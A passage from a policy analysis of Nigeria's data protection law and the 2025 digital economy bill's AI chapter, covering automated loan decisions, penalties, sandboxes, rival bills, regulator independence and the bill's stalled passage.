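3. The refusal must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Act does not mention loans, but the NDPC applies section 37 to credit, so a refused business loan would probably qualify.
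4. The lender looks for an exception. It could argue that it needed the automated decision to enter into a contract, that the trader consented, or that another written law with safeguards authorised it. Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, so a line buried in the app's terms might fail.
5. Even if an exception applies, the lender must let the trader reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. The human can still refuse the loan.
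6. If the lender ignores the request, the trader can send it a Standard Notice to Address Grievance, a form that the GAID introduced. The lender must then report its decision to the NDPC, as Mondaq explains. The trader can also complain directly to the commission or sue for any loss.
7. The NDPC can demand the lender's records and order it to comply. After an investigation it can order compensation and a penalty. For a major lender, the maximum is 10 million naira or 2% of annual gross revenue, whichever is greater.

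At best, the trader gets a human review, and compensation if the breach caused a loss. The review is useful because the reviewer might notice that the software had mistaken irregular market income for missed wages. But the process depends on the first step, and the NDPC writes that people "hardly know the existence of automated decisions".

### How the 2025 bill uses data law

The bill from Nigeria's National Assembly treats data protection as a minimum and adds to it. Section 63(1)(g) would require AI systems to comply with all applicable laws, including the NDPA. Under section 64(1)(i), AI agents, meaning the people and institutions responsible for a system, would have to follow good practice in information security and personal data protection. Section 64(1)(j) would make them cooperate with both NITDA and the NDPC.

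Section 74(2)(a) covers the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which NITDA could exempt a company from some requirements. The company would still have to meet "fundamental obligations" on data protection, safety, consumer rights and national security. The bill does not list which data protection duties are fundamental. A company testing a credit model might argue that the ban on unlawful processing is fundamental but the impact assessment is only paperwork. Section 76 would weaken that argument somewhat, because it requires participants to have security measures that comply with data protection law.

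The bill's list of enforcement orders also follows section 48 of the NDPA almost word for word. Its principles on human oversight and contesting decisions are more useful to the trader in Kano, because they are not limited to decisions that software makes alone. They would still apply if a lender had an employee click a button to approve the software's decision.

Under this design, the same loan refusal could breach both laws, and the bill's AI chapter does not settle whether NITDA or the NDPC would take the case first. Companies' duty to cooperate with both regulators does not ensure that the regulators cooperate with each other. Godwin Agaba Ochube, in allAfrica, counts at least nine bodies with overlapping powers over digital matters and no formal mechanism to coordinate them.

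### Objections and replies

Ochube objects that the NDPA governs data and not what AI systems do with it. The objection fails for the refused loan, but it holds for systems that use no personal data. A farmer could lose the harvest because an app misidentified a cassava disease, and the NDPA would not help.

Ochube's point about bias is also stronger than it looks from section 37 alone. A lender's model might reject applicants from one district twice as often as equally reliable borrowers elsewhere. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, so individual complaints may never reveal the pattern. An impact assessment could reveal it, since the lender should check for biased outcomes. But the lender carries out the assessment itself, and the NDPC reports that some organisations do not carry out assessments the law requires.

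Salami and Nwankwo see data law as a useful basis but think it fits AI poorly. Data law requires organisations to collect only what they need, use it for the stated purpose and be open about what they do. AI developers tend to collect too much, reuse data for new purposes and build opaque systems. Data law also complicates testing for bias, since a lender checking whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group may need data on ethnicity, which the NDPA treats as sensitive.

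Supporters of data law can reply that some of this friction is intended, because limits on collecting and reusing data are meant to restrain companies. They can add that Salami and Nwankwo wrote before the GAID. Richard (2025) found problems with algorithmic bias, unauthorised processing and opaque decisions despite the NDPA, but that paper appeared less than three weeks after the GAID came into force, too early to judge its effect.

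The NDPC itself does not present data law as enough. Mahmud contrasts the mandatory privacy assessment with a wider "AI System Impact Assessment", which covers fairness and social and economic effects but is only best practice. In the same presentation, Mahmud asks policymakers for comprehensive AI legislation and a dedicated AI governance body. This makes it easier to defend the claim that data protection is a foundation for AI regulation, because the claim no longer implies that the NDPA is enough on its own.

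The commission's finding that lenders often skip human review is harder to answer, because lending is where section 37 should work best. The NDPC's 2025 report repeats the finding in the same words that Madueke quotes from the 2024 report, so the commission may have reused old text instead of checking again. The 2025 report doesn't give the number of lenders or refused applicants.

The NDPC describes its enforcement as "restorative rather than punitive", meaning it prefers warnings and remedial fees to strict penalties. Its investigations fell from 213 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, and organisations filed 3,327 compliance audits in the last filing period, down from 4,691 in the one before. The commission may be running fewer but larger investigations, and it says it is now moving to full enforcement of the GAID. Still, a lender has little reason to hire reviewers based on these figures.

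The best reply is that enforcement has failed, and NITDA would face the same problem under a new AI statute. The finding is also evidence against Abdullahi's January 2026 claim that guardrails make bad actors easy to detect. Nigeria has had a guardrail on automated lending since 2023, yet its regulator can still report only a "strong suspicion" that many people lost benefits without learning why.

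Part of the problem is that nobody has settled Madueke's question of what a proper human review involves. The NDPC could settle it now, since section 61 of the Act lets it make regulations. It could require reviewers to see the applicant's data, record their reasons and have the authority to reverse the refusal. It could also make lenders report how often reviewers change the outcome. Lenders whose reviewers almost never change it would be good ones to inspect first.

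## The 2025 bill and the dispute over it

The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would be Nigeria's first AI statute, but only one of its six chapters regulates AI. Most of the rest covers electronic contracts, digital signatures and online government services. In the version published by the National Assembly, Chapter Five, on AI and other emerging technologies, fills about ten of the 58 pages. The chapter gives its powers to a "Regulatory Agency", which section 83 defines as NITDA. Lawmakers may have changed the text since it was published.

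### Duties for companies and public bodies

Section 63 sets out principles for anyone who "develops, deploys, or uses" an AI system. The system must be fair, safe and explainable, and a specific person or organisation must answer for its results. People must be able to contest its decisions, and competent humans must stay in control of it.

Read literally, "uses" is very broad. A shopkeeper who writes adverts with a chatbot would have to ensure that the chatbot is explainable, which even its developer may be unable to do. The shopkeeper would probably never face a penalty, because the bill's sanctions apply only to "AI agents", the people and institutions that develop, deploy, operate or supply a system. The bill also defines AI systems broadly, including statistical and optimisation methods as well as machine learning and generative AI, so an old formula for scoring loans could count. There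 is a case for this, since a formula can treat people as unfairly as a neural network can, but the bill would cover many companies that don't think of themselves as AI companies.

Section 64 turns the principles into duties for AI agents. They would have to manage risks, assess their systems' impact, look for discriminatory results, keep records that an independent auditor could use and publish contact details for complaints. These duties depend on the system's risk, its stage of development and the agent's "technical and economic capacity". A two-person startup testing a crop app would therefore have lighter duties than a bank that scores a million borrowers. Capacity is a questionable measure, though, because a biased loan refusal harms the borrower just as much when the lender is small.

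The bill leaves the risk levels to NITDA, which "may" create them by regulation under section 65 if the minister approves, after weighing factors such as how severe the harm could be, whether it could be reversed and whether it would fall on vulnerable groups. The bill sets no deadline for creating them. It also bans no type of AI outright and has no general requirement for companies to pass a test before launch, such as the European checks on high-risk systems that Adetokunbo Abiola describes in allAfrica.

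### Audits, penalties and lawsuits

Sections 66 and 67 would let NITDA inspect AI agents, demand documents and accredit independent auditors. The agency could also require audits and impact assessments, and suspend activities that pose "imminent or serious risks".

NITDA would still have to find the dangerous systems. Chapter Five does not create a register of AI systems, and it requires only companies in a sandbox to report incidents. Abiola gives the example of unverified screening tools that missed more than 1,247 cases of tuberculosis and were marketed as "wellness" apps, without registration as medical devices. Abiola also links AI diagnostic errors to 186 preventable deaths. The bill would let NITDA suspend such a tool whatever its label, but someone would first have to tell NITDA that it was failing. NITDA could add a register or a reporting duty by regulation, which would help a lot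 with Abdullahi's aim of detecting bad actors easily.

After an investigation, NITDA could order an AI agent to fix a violation, compensate the people it harmed, account for its profits or pay a penalty. The maximum penalty is the higher of 10 million naira and 2% of the agent's gross revenue from Nigeria in the previous financial year. The 2% figure sets the maximum when that revenue exceeds 500 million naira.

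| Annual revenue from Nigeria (naira) | 2% of revenue (naira) | Maximum penalty (naira) | Maximum as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 million | 1 million | 10 million | 20% |
| 200 million | 4 million | 10 million | 5% |
| 500 million | 10 million | 10 million | 2% |
| 5 billion | 100 million | 100 million | 2% |

NITDA could impose less than these maximums. The cap is still hardest on the smallest companies, although section 64 scales down their duties. It is low for a foreign company that has many Nigerian users but earns almost nothing from them. Such a company would risk about $7,300, at the exchange rate IAPP uses, and would probably worry more about suspension.

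Civil liability could cost more than the penalty. Section 68(3) makes AI agents liable for the "material and moral damages" their systems cause, which would normally include distress as well as lost money. It sets no cap and does not mention fault, so a court might hold a careful company liable. Abiola describes Angela Olusola, a mother of three who could not buy food or restock her business after an unaudited AI flagged her transactions as fraud and froze her account for two to three days. She could sue under the bill, but the bank and its software supplier might both count as AI agents, and the bill does not specify how a court should divide the damages between them.

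Some press reports describe a further duty that is not in the published text. WeeTracker reported in January 2026 that the bill would require annual impact assessments for high-stakes uses of AI. Section 64 would require companies to carry out impact assessments in proportion to risk, and NITDA could demand more, but the bill does not make companies file one every year. The annual document in section 69 is a report by the minister, on NITDA's recommendation, about compliance and the effects of AI across sectors.

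### Sandboxes

Section 70 requires NITDA to set up regulatory sandboxes with the regulators of each sector. A Nigerian startup with software that reads chest X-rays, for example, could apply to test it in a few clinics while NITDA relaxes some of the rules for a fixed period. Section 73 would give the startup priority because it is a local company and because it works on healthcare. The startup would report regularly on performance, complaints and incidents. At the end of the period it would have to comply in full, apply for whatever authorisation the law requires, or stop. NITDA could accept the test results as evidence of compliance, which might save the startup from repeating the work.

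Section 76 sets a condition that may be too strict. Participants must ensure that testing causes no material harm or financial loss to users or the public. If this is taken literally, a single missed diagnosis would breach it, even though the purpose of a trial is to find such mistakes while few people are exposed. NITDA would need to define "material harm" sensibly, or cautious companies would have little reason to join.

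### How the text fits Abdullahi's aims

Abdullahi attended the public hearing on the bill in November 2025. The National Assembly Library Trust Fund's *Digital Economy Bill Poised for Presidential Assent* (2025) lists Abdullahi among several officials who "fully endorsed" the bill. The account does not quote Abdullahi, so it is unclear whether they had reservations about particular sections.

Much of the bill fits what Abdullahi had been saying. The sandboxes let a regulator learn about a technology while companies are still developing it, which is close to Abdullahi's advice in Riyadh about understanding the traffic first. Scaled duties are meant to protect people without stifling small companies. Section 80 also promises grants, tax relief and access to infrastructure, in line with Abdullahi's view that a rule should help create a market.

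The bill fits Abdullahi's call for co-creation less well, since section 81 makes it optional for NITDA to invite comments on draft rules. Section 63(2) also lets NITDA amend the principles themselves by regulation, without the minister's approval. NITDA could, for example, weaken the principle of human oversight without consulting the public or returning to the National Assembly. Replacing "may" with "shall" in section 81 would be a small change, and it would bind Abdullahi's successors to the approach he recommends.

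### The rival bills

Lawmakers have proposed several other AI laws. A bill by Sada Soli, a member from Katsina State, had its first reading in the House of Representatives on 22 November 2023, as TechCabal's *Nigeria's AI bill proposes mandatory registration and licensing for developers and users* explains. It would require anyone who builds, imports or sells AI, or puts it into a commercial product, to first register with a new National Artificial Intelligence Council and get its approval. The council could also block foreign systems. These rules would give the regulator the list of systems that the 2025 bill lacks and a chance to stop the tuberculosis tools before clinics used them, but they would also delay every harmless product until the council approved it.

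The National AI Commission bill, which Digital Policy Alert lists as Senate bill 731, would create a separate commission to oversee AI development. It is the clearest alternative to giving the job to NITDA.

The Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill is mainly about foreign companies. IAPP explains that they would have to store and process Nigerian users' data in Nigeria and get NITDA's approval for every transfer abroad. Those that train AI on Nigerian data would pay 2% of their annual Nigerian revenue into an AI development fund. The transfer rule conflicts with the NDPA, which lets companies send data abroad under certain safeguards without asking a regulator first.

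Abdullahi is not known to have commented on these rival bills, and Abdullahi's other statements give mixed evidence of their position. They have argued for processing some financial transactions locally, which suggests sympathy for data localisation, but they also want easier data transfers within Africa. They prefer non-rule-based regulation, which suggests they might oppose compulsory licensing, although NITDA's own 2021 bill would have let the agency license technology companies.

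### The cost to startups

Some critics of "Nigeria's AI bill" have meant a different bill. TechCabal's *Nigeria's AI bill puts control first, but at what cost to innovation?* appeared around the time of the November 2025 hearing and never names the bill. It describes licences, an AI council and a new agency, which match Soli's bill but are not in Chapter Five. Its complaint that the law offers no sandboxes, grants or tax relief also does not apply to the 2025 bill, at least on paper. Section 80 provides for grants and tax relief but gives no amounts, so startups would depend on later budgets.

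Some of the criticism still applies. Anda Usman, who runs the data company Datum Africa, warned that a country that regulates "too early" and overdoes it ends up consuming other people's technology. This directly challenges Abdullahi's case for acting early. Large foreign companies already prepare risk assessments and audit records for other governments, while a Nigerian startup may have no compliance staff. Alex Tsado, the founder of Alliance4AI, proposed no regulation for academic and pre-commercial local projects and strict rules for large foreign models. The 2025 bill would reduce a university lab's duties but not remove them, because it covers anyone who develops AI for use in Nigeria.

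Tsado's exemption seems reasonable for a model used only in the lab. It works less well once a project has real users, since a free trial in a clinic can injure patients before the project earns any money.

Colin Nweke, a trade consultant, accepted in Channel Africa's *Nigeria moves closer to adopting binding artificial intelligence law* that the bill would raise costs in the short term. Nweke argued, plausibly, that a single clear framework could later reassure investors, who now face scattered voluntary guidelines.

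### Rules that NITDA has yet to write

Vague rules can do harm even if nobody enforces them. Odili, Onafowokan and Adefidipe (2025), in *Sacrificing Innovation in Artificial Intelligence on the Altar of Regulation*, argue that a startup may drop a good idea because it cannot understand a rule or afford a lawyer who can. Chapter Five could have this effect. A company making a tutoring app would know that its safeguards must be "proportionate", but not whether NITDA considered tutoring risky. Another gap is that the definition of AI includes the large general-purpose models behind many such apps, but the companies that make these models have no specific duties.

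The best argument for leaving the details until later is that AI changes quickly and NITDA can amend a regulation faster than the National Assembly can amend a statute. This supports leaving technical tests to NITDA, but it does not explain why the bill lacks even a short list of high-risk uses, such as credit, hiring and medical diagnosis, which NITDA could then extend. The bill also lacks a transition period for the general duties.

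Odili and colleagues want ethical standards and governance first and restrictive laws later, so that lawmakers do not legislate against "merely perceived issues". They have good reason to worry about unclear rules, but their remedy looks weak in Nigeria. Abiola describes actual harms, and lenders that already ignore the statutory duty of human review seem unlikely to follow a voluntary code.

### Who should regulate

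Section 66 would have NITDA help innovators "get new technologies to market" and also inspect and punish them. An agency with both jobs might go easy on a company whose success it had promoted. Glory Chidera Madueke, in allAfrica, reads the National AI Strategy as calling for an independent regulatory body that could review AI deployments. NITDA would not be independent under this bill. The minister would approve its risk levels, publish the annual report on how well the system was working, and give NITDA binding policy directives. Section 82 requires those directives to be "of a general nature", so the minister should not be able to order NITDA to drop a case against a particular company.

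The conflict is greater when the government runs the AI. In May 2026 the ministry launched GovGuide Nigeria, a chatbot that helps people use public services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Madueke lists its builders as the company Publica AI, the ministry, Meta and NITDA's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. If the chatbot gave thousands of people the wrong advice, NITDA would have to investigate its own unit and the ministry that directs it. NITDA's AI roadmap also includes AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks, to coordinate work between departments. The bill defines "AI agents" differently and counts public institutions among them, so NITDA would have to regulate itself.

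There are still good arguments for having NITDA regulate AI. It already clears government IT projects, and its contact with developers could help it write workable rules. A separate commission would need staff, money and several years to become effective. It would also add to the overlap between digital regulators that Godwin Agaba Ochube criticised in allAfrica. According to Idowu, NITDA argued in September that AI, cloud computing and data centres have become too closely connected for separate regulators to handle in isolation.

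A separate AI commission would also not guarantee enforcement, as the NDPC's trouble with lenders suggests. It could fail in the same way if it lacked inspectors or was reluctant to fine anyone.

The case for independent oversight is therefore strongest for government AI, where the conflict of interest is direct. The National AI Trust, which Madueke suggests could play a role, would not solve this problem because it is made up of experts and ministers, according to Digital Policy Alert. A narrower solution would let NITDA regulate companies and have an outside body handle complaints about AI run by NITDA or its ministry. The published bill does not provide for this. Chapter Five also has no appeal process of its own, so a company that disputed a suspension would presumably have to go to court.

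### From first reading to December 2026

The communications ministry proposed the bill in 2024, according to THISDAYLIVE. Adesanya reported in *Bill on e-Governance, Digital Economy Scales Second Reading at Senate* that Senator Shuaib Salisu sponsored it in the Senate, where it had its first reading on 3 July 2025. The second reading followed five days later, according to News Express' *Senate moves to legalise AI, E-Governance* (2025).

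Officials then made several predictions that proved wrong. At the November 2025 hearing, the committee chairs planned to hold the third reading and reconcile the Senate and House versions within a week. Bosun Tijani, the minister, said President Tinubu was waiting to sign the bill that same week. By January 2026 the forecast was the end of March. In June, Salisu said the bill was in its third reading and would be ready for the president "in the next few weeks or months", according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Senate to pass digital economy bill for e-governance, amend cybercrime act*. In July he said it would take a few weeks. The Senate then adjourned until September, Ogundapo (2026) reported in *NASS Roundup*.

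A third reading is normally a chamber's final vote, so a bill that stays at that stage for weeks is probably waiting for that vote. The public record does not explain the delay. The National Assembly's bill tracker marks every stage "Not Available", including the second reading, which the Senate certainly held. There is no report that the bill passed, so it was probably still pending in early December 2026.

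The bill has probably changed since it was published. In July, Salisu described a 78-page document that sorts AI systems into "about four or five" categories with different requirements for deployment. The published version is 20 pages shorter and has no such categories. If the new version contains them, they would address part of the complaint about unwritten rules, but no newer text has appeared.

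Salisu also said he had amended the bill in 2024 and again in 2026, the second time to match the United Nations convention on cybercrime. But this bill did not have its first reading until 2025, so he may have been thinking partly of the Cybercrime Act, which the Senate was revising at the same time. If so, the extra pages might have little to do with AI.

The current National Assembly's term ends in June 2027. A bill it has not passed by then would normally have to start again. Nigeria's 2021 bill for an AI and robotics agency had already failed to pass.
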